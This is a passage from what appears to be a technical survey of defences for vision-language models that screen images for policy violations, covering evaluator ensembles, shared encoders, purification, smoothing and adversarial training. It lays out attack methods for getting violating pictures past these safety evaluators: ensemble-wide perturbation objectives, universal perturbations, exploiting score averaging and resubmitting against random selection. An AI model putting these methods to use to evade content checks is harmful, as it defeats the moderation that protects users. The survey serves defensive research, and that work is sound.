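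Newer models were not always harder to fool. The 2025 method did better on Claude Sonnet 4.6 than on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, despite the stricter test. The designs of these models are not public, so it is hard to say why one company's newer models were harder to fool and another's were easier.

The 2026 method used the same three surrogates as the 2025 one and recovered most of the drop in success rate. GPT-5.4's low rate under the older attack was therefore weak evidence of how well it would resist a better one. The success rate of AnyAttack, another 2025 method, also fell, from 42% on GPT-4o in Li and colleagues' test to 2.3% on GPT-5.4.

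Li and colleagues examined failed attempts by three earlier methods and found that between 6% and 76% of the models' descriptions were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". Gemini 2.0 gave vague descriptions most often and GPT-4o generally least often. The published success rates count all the vague descriptions as failures, although the attacks had disrupted them.

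## Ensembles of evaluators and shared vision encoders

Perturbations often transfer only partly from one model to another, so a company might have several evaluators check each picture in the hope that one will catch what the others miss. Such an ensemble helps less the more often its members are wrong about the same pictures, and evaluators that share a vision encoder are especially likely to make the same mistakes.

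### What a second evaluator adds

Suppose that two evaluators each miss 10% of violating pictures. If their misses are independent, both miss the same picture 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). In practice some pictures are hard for both, and the correlation ρ measures how far the misses coincide. It is 0 when they are independent and 1 when the evaluators always miss the same pictures. If each evaluator misses a share p, then

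share missed by both = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the probability that both evaluators miss a violating picture is 0.01 + 0.045, or 5.5%. Out of 1,000 violating pictures, one evaluator misses 100, two independent evaluators both miss 10, and two correlated ones both miss 55.

Adding more evaluators may help very little. Suppose that about 5.26% of violating pictures mislead every evaluator for the same reason, and that each evaluator independently misses 5% of the rest. Each evaluator still misses 10% in total, and ρ is still 0.5 for any two evaluators. Adding a third lowers the share that all of them miss from 5.5% to 5.28%, and no number of evaluators can bring it below 5.26%.

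### Any alarm, majority vote or average

The company also has to decide how to combine the evaluators' verdicts. It can flag a picture if any evaluator flags it, if most of them do, or if their average score is too low.

The table compares the first two rules for a service that checks 100,000 pictures, 1,000 of which break its policy. Each evaluator misses 10% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless pictures. The third column uses the example above, in which some pictures mislead every evaluator. The evaluators' false alarms are independent of one another in every column.

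| Rule | Violations missed, independent misses | Violations missed, shared cause | Harmless pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 100 | 100 | 4,950 |
| Three evaluators, any alarm | 1 | 53 | 14,120 |
| Three evaluators, majority | 28 | 60 | 718 |

If the evaluators' misses are independent, flagging a picture whenever any evaluator raises an alarm catches nearly every violation, but reviewers have to look at almost three times as many harmless pictures as with one evaluator. If many misses have a shared cause, this rule catches only about seven more violations than a majority vote and produces about 13,400 more false alarms.

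An attack changes this comparison, because the attacker has to mislead all three evaluators under the any-alarm rule but only two under a majority vote. If the service averages the scores, misleading one evaluator may be enough. Suppose three evaluators give a violating picture safety scores of 20, 25 and 30, and the service flags averages below 50. If a perturbation raises the lowest score to 100, the average rises to 51.7 and the picture passes, although the other two evaluators still rate it unsafe.

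Averaging takes into account how low each judge's score is. If three judges score a picture 55, 55 and 10, a majority vote at the same threshold would pass it, but the average of 40 would flag it.

The any-alarm rule also has a weakness. Shi and colleagues showed that perturbations can make safety models flag harmless pictures. Under this rule, an attacker who wants to flood the review queue would need to mislead only one member of the ensemble.

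### When evaluators share an encoder

Let f be a vision encoder that three evaluators share, and let h₁, h₂ and h₃ stand for everything that comes after it in each of them. For a picture v, their reports are

h₁(f(v)), h₂(f(v)) and h₃(f(v))

If an attacker makes f(v + δ) resemble the encoding of a garden party, all three language models receive vectors like those of a garden party. Their reports may be worded differently, but all three will probably omit the wound. A reviewer may trust three matching reports more than one, although all three result from the same error.

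Mei and colleagues tested how widely such an error spreads by running their encoder-only attack on three models that combine CLIP with different language models. With changes of up to 4/255, the average captioning score fell by 94.5%, from 104.8 to 5.8. The score of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 fell from 119.2 to 6.5, so its larger language model did not protect it.

The damage varied by task. Average accuracy fell by 75.7% on questions about text in pictures and by 45.2% on a more general set of questions. Mei and colleagues suggest that a model relies more on the prompt when it answers a question than when it writes a caption. The attention weights they measured were consistent with this, although the weight on the image differed only slightly (0.08 for questions and 0.10 for captions). Two evaluators with the same encoder can therefore fail at different rates if one describes pictures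 and the other answers questions about them.

An attacker normally optimises a new perturbation for each picture. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, looked for a single pattern that would work on any picture and on many CLIP encoders at once:

minimise the average similarity(fᵢ(v + δ), fᵢ(v)) over many pictures v and encoders fᵢ

They allowed changes of up to 12/255 and used pools of 16, 32 and 64 encoders. They report that a single pattern misled both encoders outside the pool and vision-language models, across different image datasets and tasks including classification and captioning. Larger pools produced patterns that transferred better. In another version of the attack, the pattern pushed every image towards a text description the attacker chose.

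A single perturbation can make an ensemble of evaluators fail on a whole stream of pictures. Defenders can easily test an ensemble by adding the same perturbation to thousands of violating pictures and counting how many get past every evaluator. Huang and colleagues published a collection of such perturbations for research.

### Do different encoders help?

Evaluators with different encoders should share fewer weaknesses. Qian and Kang (2026), in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, provide some early evidence from shopping agents, models that choose products from a screenshot. They perturbed the picture of an expensive item by up to 8/255 so that an agent told to buy the cheapest one would select it anyway. This worked 82% of the time on a model with a CLIP encoder. In a small additional test, it worked 52% of the time with EVA-CLIP, a CLIP variant, 45% with Google's SigLIP and 39% with InternViT,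 the encoder of the InternVL models.

Qian and Kang call these results preliminary and only indicative. Even the lowest rate is high compared with the 4% of cases in which the CLIP-based agent chose the expensive item without an attack. The success rates are separate for each model, so they do not show how often an attack would mislead a panel. An attack that had to mislead the CLIP, SigLIP and InternViT models together would succeed about 14% of the time (0.82 × 0.45 × 0.39) if the models failed independently, and 39% of the time if every picture that misled the InternViT model also misled the other two. Finding out which figure is closer would require recording the verdicts of all three models on the same pictures.

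Mei and colleagues tested transfer between encoders in both directions. They made perturbations on the ordinary CLIP encoder and on FARE, a version of CLIP trained further to resist perturbations. The table gives captioning scores, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 for the two LLaVA models and 16/255 for the rest.

| Model under test | Unaltered pictures | Perturbed on CLIP | Perturbed on FARE |
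|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 with CLIP | 115.5 | 3.7 | 38.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with FARE | 102.4 | 100.4 | 48.6 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 96.7 | 55.2 | 8.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 132.3 | 124.9 | 88.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 138.5 | 131.2 | 101.4 |

Perturbations made using CLIP had little effect on three of the four models with other encoders. The drops of about 5% on mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL could be partly due to chance, since the scores for unaltered pictures come from the full datasets and those for perturbed pictures come from 500 pictures. Qwen-VL's encoder is also a CLIP model, but a much larger one, so the type of encoder doesn't reliably predict whether two evaluators share a weakness.

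Perturbations made on FARE transferred much better. Mei and colleagues explain that FARE resists small, superficial changes, so the attacker has to alter features that matter to other encoders too. A robust encoder protects the evaluator that uses it, but if its weights are public, attackers can also use it to make perturbations that work on other evaluators.

The results on commercial models are less encouraging. Nie and colleagues misled ten of them most of the time with perturbations made on three public CLIP encoders, and the ten models are unlikely to all use one of those three. Unlike the attack by Mei and colleagues, theirs used several encoders and aimed for a particular false scene instead of merely moving away from the true one, and both differences probably help transfer.

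Qian and Kang also found that using more than one surrogate model helps the attacker. Perturbations made on a single surrogate worked 13% of the time on GPT-4o, 11% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 9% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding a second surrogate raised the rates to 41%, 39% and 35%. All three are 2024 models, and the attacker knew the screen layout, so the increase is more informative than the rates. An attacker can respond to a more varied panel of evaluators by using more varied surrogates.

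A second check may help more if it works differently from the first. In the same experiments, a separate step that verified the price before the agent acted reduced the attack's success rate from 82% to 12%, but it also lowered the agent's accuracy without an attack from 96% to 88%. A price is a number that another program can read and compare, but an open wound has no such number, so a second check on gore will probably be another vision model. Qian and Kang also point out that an attacker could target the program that reads the price.

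### One model with several encoders

Some developers put more than one encoder in a vision-language model, and its language model receives vectors from all of them. Such a model can be much easier to mislead than a panel of separate models, even though it resembles an ensemble.

Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, tested the arrangement in LLaVA. They used two large encoders already trained on perturbed images (here called Robust G and Robust H) and combined Robust G with CLIP, FARE or Robust H, giving each encoder its own projection. The table shows captioning scores on 500 pictures under a white-box attack.

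| Encoders | Unaltered | Changes up to 4/255 | Changes up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.5 | 12.4 | 8.4 |
| FARE | 117.9 | 61.1 | 46.7 |
| Robust G | 110.4 | 93.2 | 75.6 |
| Robust H | 108.4 | 93.8 | 72.7 |
| Robust G and CLIP | 125.9 | 18.1 | 10.9 |
| Robust G and FARE | 116.8 | 64.8 | 49.3 |
| Robust G and Robust H | 108.9 | 94.4 | 77.1 |

Each combination performed much like its weaker encoder under attack. With Robust G alone, the model scored 93.2 at 4/255. Adding CLIP lowered the score to 18.1, only slightly better than CLIP alone, even though the language model still received the vectors from Robust G. Adding the second robust encoder brought almost no improvement.

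A likely reason is that the language model had learned to rely mainly on CLIP, which gave it better information about ordinary pictures. Adding Robust G to CLIP barely changed the scores on unaltered pictures, and nothing in that training taught the model to switch to Robust G when CLIP's vectors were wrong.

In a panel, each model gives its own verdict, and under the any-alarm rule a picture has to mislead all of them. The share of attacks that succeed can't be higher than the share that succeed against the most robust member:

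panel's miss rate ≤ lowest miss rate of any member

Adding a weak evaluator to such a panel may cause more false alarms but can't cause more misses. In a single model, however, adding a weak encoder can undo most of the protection a robust one gives.

The finding needs confirmation from other groups and on other designs. Malik and colleagues studied combined encoders again in 2026, but that study has the same first author and also uses LLaVA. Training the language model on pictures that mislead only one encoder might teach it to detect when the two disagree, but the 2025 experiments did not include such training.

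### Why agreement on ordinary errors is a poor test

A company could try to choose independent evaluators by comparing their past mistakes. Researchers have done this for language models, mostly with text questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard's data, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. Larger and more accurate models also tended to make the same errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

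Goel and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*: as models become more capable, their mistakes become more alike. They also found that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Their measure of similarity builds on a simpler one, which corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

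κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here, two evaluators agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. If each is wrong 10% of the time, independent errors would produce 82% agreement (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). With ρ = 0.5 they agree 91% of the time, and κ is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. When two evaluators have the same error rate, κ equals ρ, so a company can calculate κ from labelled pictures and use it as ρ in the formula for joint misses.

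A high κ is a good reason not to rely on a pair of evaluators, but a low κ is only weak evidence that the pair will resist an attack, because κ describes an average over ordinary pictures and an attacker can search for exceptions. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* showed in an experiment that searching through just 16 pictures can find such exceptions.

Low transfer between two evaluators doesn't prove that a panel is safe either. The simple judge in the earlier example is a weighted sum of pixel values, and a perturbation of 8/255 raised its log-odds of "yes" by 10.6, from −5 to 5.6. If a second judge has weights of the same size but unrelated signs, the same perturbation typically moves its log-odds by about 0.018, so a transfer test would find no common weakness.

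But the two judges' weights, though unrelated, have the same sign for about half the pixel values. An attacker who knows both sets of weights can change only those values and raise both scores by half of 10.6, or 5.3. Each judge's log-odds rise to 0.3, and its probability of "yes" goes from 0.7% to about 58%.

Adding a third unrelated judge makes no difference here. The attacker moves each pixel value in the direction that raises the scores of at least two of the three judges. About three quarters of the changes raise any one judge's score and the rest lower it, so the score still rises by half of the original amount. With four judges the rise is about 4.0, which is too small to bring the log-odds above zero, but a budget of 11/255 would be enough. In general, the budget needed to mislead a panel of such judges grows only roughly as the square root of their number.

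Real evaluators are more complex than simple sums, and attacking several of them may be harder than this example suggests. But they also learn from similar pictures, which helps the attacker.

### Attacks on the whole ensemble

To attack a panel directly, the attacker adds up the members' losses and looks for one perturbation that lowers the total:

minimise L₁(v + δ) + L₂(v + δ) + … + Lₖ(v + δ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i

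Schaeffer and colleagues jailbroke eight models at once with a single image, which shows that a panel of known models can fail together even when images made using one member rarely work on another. They did not limit the image to small changes, so an imperceptible change might not have been enough.

Ensemble defences for image classifiers have often failed against attackers who knew how they worked. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong*, combined several defences and found that an attacker who knew the combination could still defeat it with small changes. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 more recently published defences, including an ensemble whose members had been trained to make different predictions. Many of the original tests had used attacks poorly suited to the defence.

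A test of a panel should therefore include an attack on all its members together. The most useful result is the share of violating pictures that get past every member, because the members' separate miss rates don't determine it. If three evaluators each miss 30% of perturbed pictures, anywhere from 0% to 30% could get past all three.

### Private and randomly chosen members

Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreak failed on models outside the group of eight it attacked, so a private evaluator, whose gradients the attacker can't compute, could have stopped it. Such an evaluator is less likely to stop perturbations that make models misidentify what an image shows, because these often transfer to closed models.

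Keeping an evaluator's weights secret is of limited use if its encoder is public. Mei and colleagues needed only the encoder, so a private language model on top of the standard CLIP encoder would have given little protection. Further training on private data may not be enough either, since perturbations made on general models also misled the specialised safety judges that Wang and colleagues tested. A private evaluator is more useful in an ensemble if its encoder is also private and separately trained.

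Secrecy can also weaken if the service returns scores or verdicts that an attacker can learn from. The attacker learns much less if a private evaluator's verdicts go only to reviewers, but may still find out whether a picture was published.

A company can also choose evaluators at random for each picture. Suppose that it has ten and uses three at a time, and that a perturbed picture misleads seven of the ten. If the service flags on any alarm, the picture passes only when all three come from those seven:

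(7 × 6 × 5) / (10 × 9 × 8) ≈ 29%

Suppose a perturbed picture fools seven of ten evaluators. It would pass a single randomly chosen evaluator 70% of the time. Running all ten and rejecting any picture that at least one flags would catch it every time, but would take more computation and cause more false alarms. Choosing one at random avoids most of that computation, and the attacker still has to prepare for evaluators that may not be used.

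Choosing evaluators at random works less well if the attacker can try again. If the service makes a new random choice for each attempt, a picture with a 29% chance of passing each time has about an 82% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The service could prevent this by using the same three evaluators whenever someone resubmits a picture, though it would also have to recognise slightly altered copies. Random choice gives no protection against a perturbation that misleads all ten evaluators, which is more likely if they share an encoder.

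## Cleaning the input before the evaluator sees it

A company can process every picture before its evaluator sees it, in the hope of destroying any perturbation. Researchers call this purification. It requires no retraining, and it works even with an evaluator rented from another firm. Methods range from those that need the least computation and barely change the picture to the strongest, which redraw it.

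### Resizing and compression

Shrinking a picture replaces groups of neighbouring pixels with their average. If a perturbation makes some pixels in a group lighter and others darker, the changes partly cancel. But changes that a whole group shares remain, and an attacker can look for those. Attackers have good reason to do this because LLaVA-1.5 and many other models accept only one picture size, so the software resizes most pictures anyway.

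JPEG compression is more selective. It cuts the picture into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually most heavily for the finest. This removes fine patterns faint enough to round to zero and keeps stronger ones.

*Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a trainable form of JPEG compression on LLaVA-1.5, against an attacker who did not know about it. Changes of up to 2/255 cut the model's captioning score from 115.5 to 4.0, and compression restored it to 106.4. At 4/255 compression restored the score only to 77.2, and at 16/255 only to 5.0. Compression takes about a hundredth of a second per picture, but an attacker can defeat it just by making larger changes.

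Zhu, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *CODEFEND*, add that simple methods like these are often less effective against attackers who know about them.

### Random noise

Adding random noise to a tampered image would do almost nothing to counter the tampering if the evaluator simply adds up weighted pixel values, because the random changes mostly cancel out.

Malik and colleagues found that noise still helps real models. It brought the vectors of attacked pictures closer to those of the originals, raising their similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. The same noise raised LLaVA-1.5's captioning and question-answering scores from close to zero to levels comparable with models trained to resist perturbations. Scores on unaltered pictures barely fell.

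They propose that CLIP's training leaves ordinary pictures in broad, stable regions, where a small movement changes little, and that the perturbation pushes a picture's vectors from there into an unstable spot. In their measurements, the same noise moved the vectors of attacked pictures much further than those of ordinary ones. If this is right, a perturbation depends on a delicate arrangement of pixel changes, which a sum of pixel values does not capture.

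An attacker who expects noise can look for a perturbation that works on average over many random draws of the noise n:

maximise the average of L(v + δ + n, t, y_true), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i

Malik and colleagues also tried this attack, and adding noise still improved the scores substantially, but they report that the benefit does not extend to a fully adaptive white-box attacker. They present noise as a practical defence against attackers who do not know how a service processes its pictures.

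They also tried the simpler step of warning the model in its prompt that the picture might be perturbed, but this helped only slightly against a strong attack.

### Diffusion purification

Noise strong enough to mask a larger perturbation also degrades the picture. Diffusion purification adds noise to the suspect picture, then tries to repair the damage with a diffusion model, the type of image generator that includes Stable Diffusion. These models are trained to recover pictures from noise, so the model can remove the added noise and fill in what pictures usually contain.

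The noising step follows a formula:

x(t) = √α(t) × (v + δ) + √(1 − α(t)) × n

Here n is Gaussian noise (random values that follow a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, and t runs from 0 to 1. At t = 0, α is 1 and the picture is unchanged. As t approaches 1, α falls almost to 0 and the picture becomes almost entirely noise.

DiffPure, a 2022 method that made this approach popular, uses a fixed t, set to 0.075 for perturbations with a limit on each pixel value. With the usual noise schedule, α is then about 0.94, so the picture keeps 97% of its contrast. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is common in diffusion models, the noise has a typical size of about 32 of the 255 brightness steps, four times a perturbation budget of 8/255. At t = 0.02, the noise would be only about 10 steps.

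Too little noise leaves part of the perturbation in place, while too much removes so much of the original that the diffusion model generates new content to replace it. *ADBM* (2024) measured this trade-off in DiffPure on small images. As the number of noising steps increased, accuracy under attack kept rising and accuracy on unaltered images kept falling.

### Choosing the amount of noise for each picture

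Fu and colleagues designed DiffCAP, which chooses how much noise to add to each picture. At each step, it adds a little noise, runs a CLIP encoder on the result, and compares the new vector with the previous one. The vectors change a lot at first. When the cosine similarity between successive vectors reaches a threshold, DiffCAP stops adding noise and passes the picture to the diffusion model.

To set the threshold, Fu and colleagues added noise step by step to 100 pairs of original and perturbed pictures until the similarity between successive steps was statistically indistinguishable for the two groups. They used the average similarity at that point, about 0.96. In further tests, thresholds between 0.95 and 0.97 gave similar results, even on unusual material such as black-and-white sketches.

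The table shows LLaVA-1.5's captioning scores when the attacker did not know about the cleaning.

| Cleaning | Unaltered | Changes up to 2/255 | Changes up to 4/255 | Changes up to 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| DiffPure | 106.5 | 108.4 | 105.0 | 100.0 |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 | 119.6 | 116.9 | 109.7 |

Both methods removed nearly all the damage, but DiffCAP took about half as long (1.1 seconds per picture, compared with 2.3). The apparent improvement on unaltered pictures is probably chance, because DiffCAP lowered the score from 125.9 to 122.2 in a smaller sample. Cleaning 100,000 pictures with DiffCAP would take about 31 hours on one processor of the kind used in the test.

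Fu and colleagues also ran DiffPure with t = 0.02, lower than the standard setting. Against an attack at 2/255, it trailed DiffCAP by 5.2 points, compared with 11.2 at the standard setting. Against a stronger attack at 8/255, it trailed by 18.2 points, compared with 11.7 with the standard one. The lower setting therefore preserved more of the picture but removed too little of the larger perturbation.

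DiffCAP does not entirely solve this problem. Fu and colleagues set a minimum amount of noise for attacks above 4/255, which they could do because they knew the perturbation budget. A real service does not know the budget, so it would have to apply the minimum to every picture.

The method also worked against perturbations designed to make a model give a chosen false description. Fu and colleagues made these using public CLIP encoders and tested them on MiniGPT-4. The similarity between the model's answers and the attacker's target text averaged 0.730 without cleaning and 0.465 with it, compared with 0.419 for unaltered pictures. This matters for closed evaluators because this kind of perturbation transfers to them best.

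A third method, CLIPure, shows why a company should test purification on its own evaluator. CLIPure corrects the encoder's output rather than the picture. It changes only the vector that summarises the whole image, which is the one a CLIP classifier uses. In one test at 4/255, a CLIP classifier identified 80.1% of perturbed pictures correctly with CLIPure and none without it. Under the same budget, LLaVA-1.5 scored 3.4 on captions with CLIPure and 3.1 without it. Fu and colleagues suggest that the gain is small because the language model writes its captions from the patch vectors, which CLIPure doesn't change.

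Zhu and colleagues trained a Stable Diffusion-based image editor to remove perturbations specifically, using pairs of perturbed and original pictures. They report that it also works on attacks it was not trained on, but note that learned cleaners in general depend heavily on their training data.

### Purified pictures are not the originals

In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that purification moves a perturbed image further from its original. They perturbed small images by up to 8/255 and purified them with a diffusion model. The average distance from the original rose from 1.08 to 3.64, and the largest change to any single value rose from 0.031 to 0.316 of the value range.

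The results for DiffCAP fit this finding. Fu and colleagues report a standard measure of how closely cleaned pictures match their originals. For LLaVA's pictures, it corresponds to a typical difference of about 8 brightness steps per value, whereas the perturbations in that test changed no value by more than 4 steps.

Liu and Wei explain the benefit of purification differently. When they fixed the random numbers that a diffusion model uses, a cluster of slightly different pictures with a radius of 1.0 came out with a radius of 0.24. The purifier was therefore turning similar inputs into nearly the same output, which makes it harder for an attacker to change the result. Models that compressed the differences more also gave greater real protection.

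When the random numbers varied, they affected the output about 170 times as much as the differences between the inputs did. That makes the purifier hard to attack, but also hard to test.

### Why adaptive tests decide the matter

Write c for the purifier. An attacker who knows about it no longer needs a perturbation that misleads the evaluator directly. They need one that misleads the evaluator after cleaning:

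maximise L(c(v + δ), t, y_true), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i

Diffusion purification is difficult to test well with an adaptive attack, which is designed with the purifier in mind. The gradient has to pass through every denoising step, which takes a lot of computation, and it changes with each random draw. A test that uses a poor gradient may miss a misleading picture within the perturbation limit, making the purifier look stronger than it is. This problem is known as gradient masking.

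DiffPure's record shows how much the test matters. Liu and Wei recount four estimates of how many perturbed CIFAR-10 images a classifier gets right behind it:

| Test | Correct under attack |
|---|---|
| DiffPure's original evaluation | 70.64% |
| Re-evaluation with full gradients, averaged over random draws | 46.84% |
| *ADBM* | 45.83% |
| Test with the random numbers fixed and known to the attacker | 16.8% |

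DiffPure did not change between these tests. *ADBM* describes the earlier adaptive tests as insufficient, and *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) analysed the existing testing methods and recommended a different one. Later attempts to improve purification have had similar trouble. Some purifiers use a guidance signal to steer the reconstruction, and *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) reports that ignoring the attack's effect on this signal reduced accuracy under attack by 22.78%.

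Researchers disagree about whether the lowest figure is fair. A real service can draw new random numbers for every picture and keep them secret, so an attacker would normally do worse than in the test that gave the 16.8% figure. Liu and Wei argue that only the protection that remains with fixed randomness is genuine, and that the rest comes from the difficulty of finding the right attack direction. A better search could reduce that difficulty, and an attacker who can resubmit a picture can wait for a favourable draw.

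Fu and colleagues tested DiffCAP against an attacker who knew the whole procedure. With changes of up to 8/255, LLaVA-1.5 scored 114.9 on captions, compared with 125.9 for unaltered pictures without cleaning. The attack was probably too weak to establish so strong a result. Its gradients treated the purifier as though it returned every picture unchanged, and the test used only 100 pictures from each dataset.

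That shortcut is reasonable only if purification barely changes an image, and the distances Liu and Wei measured suggest otherwise. The shortcut also gave the attacker no information about how changing the pixels would affect when DiffCAP stops adding noise. The re-evaluation that cut DiffPure's figure to 46.84% used full gradients. Until DiffCAP is tested the same way, its results are good evidence that it works against attackers who do not know about the cleaning, but weak evidence that it works against those who do.

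### Randomised smoothing

Testing a defence with attacks can show that it fails but can't prove that it will hold. Randomised smoothing provides a limited proof. The service makes many copies of a picture, adds different Gaussian noise to each, asks the evaluator the same question about every copy, and reports the most common answer.

Suppose that the most common answer has a probability of at least p_A, and that no other answer has a probability above p_B. Then no perturbation shorter than R can change the reported answer, whatever the attacker knows:

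R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared values. Fu and colleagues credit the result to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, who published it in 2019.

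The proof works because a small perturbation shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly. Most of the copies could just as well have come from the original picture, so the vote cannot change much.

With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius is

(0.25/2) × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.32

An 8/255 change to every value of a 336 by 336 colour image has a length of

0.0314 × √338,688 ≈ 18.3

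The perturbation's length is about 57 times the guarantee's radius of 0.32. The guarantee covers a change to every value only if each value moves by less than about a seventh of one brightness step. If each changed value moves by 8 steps, the guarantee covers changes to about 104 of the 338,688 values.

Such heavy noise gives so little protection because little of it lies along the direction the attacker chose. The noise has a typical length of about 145, much longer than the perturbation, but it is spread over all 338,688 values in random directions, so its typical size along the attacker's direction is only 0.25.

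More consistent answers do not increase the radius enough. Even if 99.99% of the noisy copies gave the same answer, the radius would be only 0.93. To establish that level of agreement with 95% confidence, the service would need about 30,000 copies of one picture, all giving the same answer. Cleaning each copy with a diffusion model first makes the answers more consistent. Liu and Wei cite work in which this produced useful guarantees for classifiers, but the formula still limits the radius.

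More noise does not solve the problem either. With p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, covering a perturbation of length 18.3 would take noise with a σ of about 14, or 14 times the full range of a pixel. No evaluator could recognise anything in such a picture. Fu and colleagues prove that enough noise will restore a perturbed picture's original classification, but their proof uses this formula and assumes that the evaluator still recognises the original picture under the noise. That assumption is unrealistic for perturbations of this length, so the case for DiffCAP rests on its experiments.

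An uncertified picture is not necessarily vulnerable, since most large perturbations don't change the evaluator's answer. The guarantee also means only that the answer will stay the same, not that it is correct. If the evaluator labels an open wound harmless in most of the noisy copies of the unaltered picture, smoothing preserves that mistake. The guarantee applies to a fixed set of answers, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and not directly to a written description.

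### Cleaning can remove the evidence

Most studies use caption quality to measure how much purification degrades an image, but small details have little effect on caption quality. A reviewer may need those details to spot a policy violation, such as a small badge on a uniform or a legible address on an envelope, and an image judge may need them to notice a misspelt shop sign.

Fu and colleagues' results on text in pictures give some idea of the loss. The table shows LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on unaltered pictures.

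| Cleaning | Questions about text in pictures | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 74.5% |
| JPEG compression | 34.6% | 68.8% |
| DiffPure | 20.9% | 67.3% |
| DiffCAP | 28.3% | 70.3% |

With DiffPure, the model lost about 44% of its correct answers on text, but only about 10% on general questions. With DiffCAP, it lost about 24% and 6%. Under attack at 4/255, accuracy on text with DiffCAP was 28.9%, about the same as with DiffCAP on unaltered pictures. DiffCAP had therefore removed the effect of the perturbation, and nearly all the remaining loss came from the cleaning itself.

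JPEG compression preserved text better than either diffusion method. With perturbations of up to 2/255, it also gave higher accuracy than DiffPure (27.2% versus 22.0%), but it was far worse at protecting captions from larger perturbations. The best method therefore depends on the evaluator's task.

Diffusion purification poses another risk when the evaluator is looking for a generator's mistakes. A diffusion model makes an image look more like a typical picture, so it might turn a hand with six fingers into one with five, or smooth away the odd textures that identify a picture as generated. The evaluator would then approve a better picture than the one the user receives. None of these studies measured how often this happens. Cleaning may also damage an invisible watermark such as SynthID, which is a faint pattern in the image, so a service should check for watermarks in the original file.

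One way to limit the loss is to run the evaluator on both the original and the cleaned picture, and flag the picture if it finds a violation in either. The original keeps the fine detail, and the cleaned version may reveal a large violation that a perturbation was hiding. A disagreement between the two results can itself be a sign of tampering. This method doubles the number of evaluations and adds false alarms. It can also miss a violation that is both small and perturbed, since the perturbation can hide it in the original and the cleaning can erase it from the copy.

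## Training vision encoders to resist perturbations

A company that controls its evaluator's weights can train the model on perturbed pictures until it answers correctly despite the perturbations. Researchers call this adversarial training, and in vision-language models they have applied it mainly to the vision encoder. LLaVA-1.5 loses nearly all of its captioning score to perturbations of 8/255 when it uses an ordinary encoder, but has kept between about 40% and 75% of it with the best robust encoders, depending on the study.

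### Preparing for the worst perturbation

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, θ, to lower its loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each picture that an attacker could make within the budget:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(v + δ, t, y_true) over every δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

The inner problem, in square brackets, is an untargeted attack. The outer problem is ordinary training on the pictures the attack produces. The developer attacks the current model, adjusts its weights so that it answers correctly despite the attack, and then attacks the adjusted model. Because the perturbations are new each time, the model can't just memorise them.

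The simple judge that adds up weighted pixel values shows why adversarial training helps and why it can reduce accuracy on unaltered pictures. Suppose a faint pattern across all 338,688 values of a picture, with weights averaging 0.001 in size, adds 3 to the log-odds of the right answer. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can move the same sum by 10.6, so in the worst case the pattern contributes −7.6. Adversarial training reduces those weights, so the attacker can move the sum less, but the judge also loses some of the 3 points on unaltered pictures. Most robust models do somewhat worse on ordinary pictures, as Ilyas and colleagues' account of useful but fragile features would predict.

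The inner search takes a lot of computation because every step requires another pass through the model. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) write in *Double Visual Defense* that adversarial training often adds 5 to 10 times as much computation. Developers therefore keep the search short during training and use a much longer one for testing.

### Fine-tuning an encoder that is already in use

Briefly retraining only the encoder and putting it back into the finished model takes the least compute. An early method, TeCoA, trained CLIP to assign perturbed photographs to the right classes in ImageNet, a large set of labelled pictures. This made CLIP more robust but distorted its vectors for other subjects. The training also controlled only the direction of each vector, while a language model trained on CLIP's output uses the length too.

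Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, designed FARE to avoid both problems. If f₀ is the original encoder and f the new one, the training objective is

minimise the average of [ the maximum of ‖f(v + δ) − f₀(v)‖² over every δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

The new encoder is trained to give a perturbed picture the same vector that CLIP gave the original. The allowed perturbations include no change at all (δ = 0), so training also keeps the vectors of unaltered pictures close to CLIP's. The method needs no labels, and the language model doesn't have to be retrained. Two passes through ImageNet were enough, which took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

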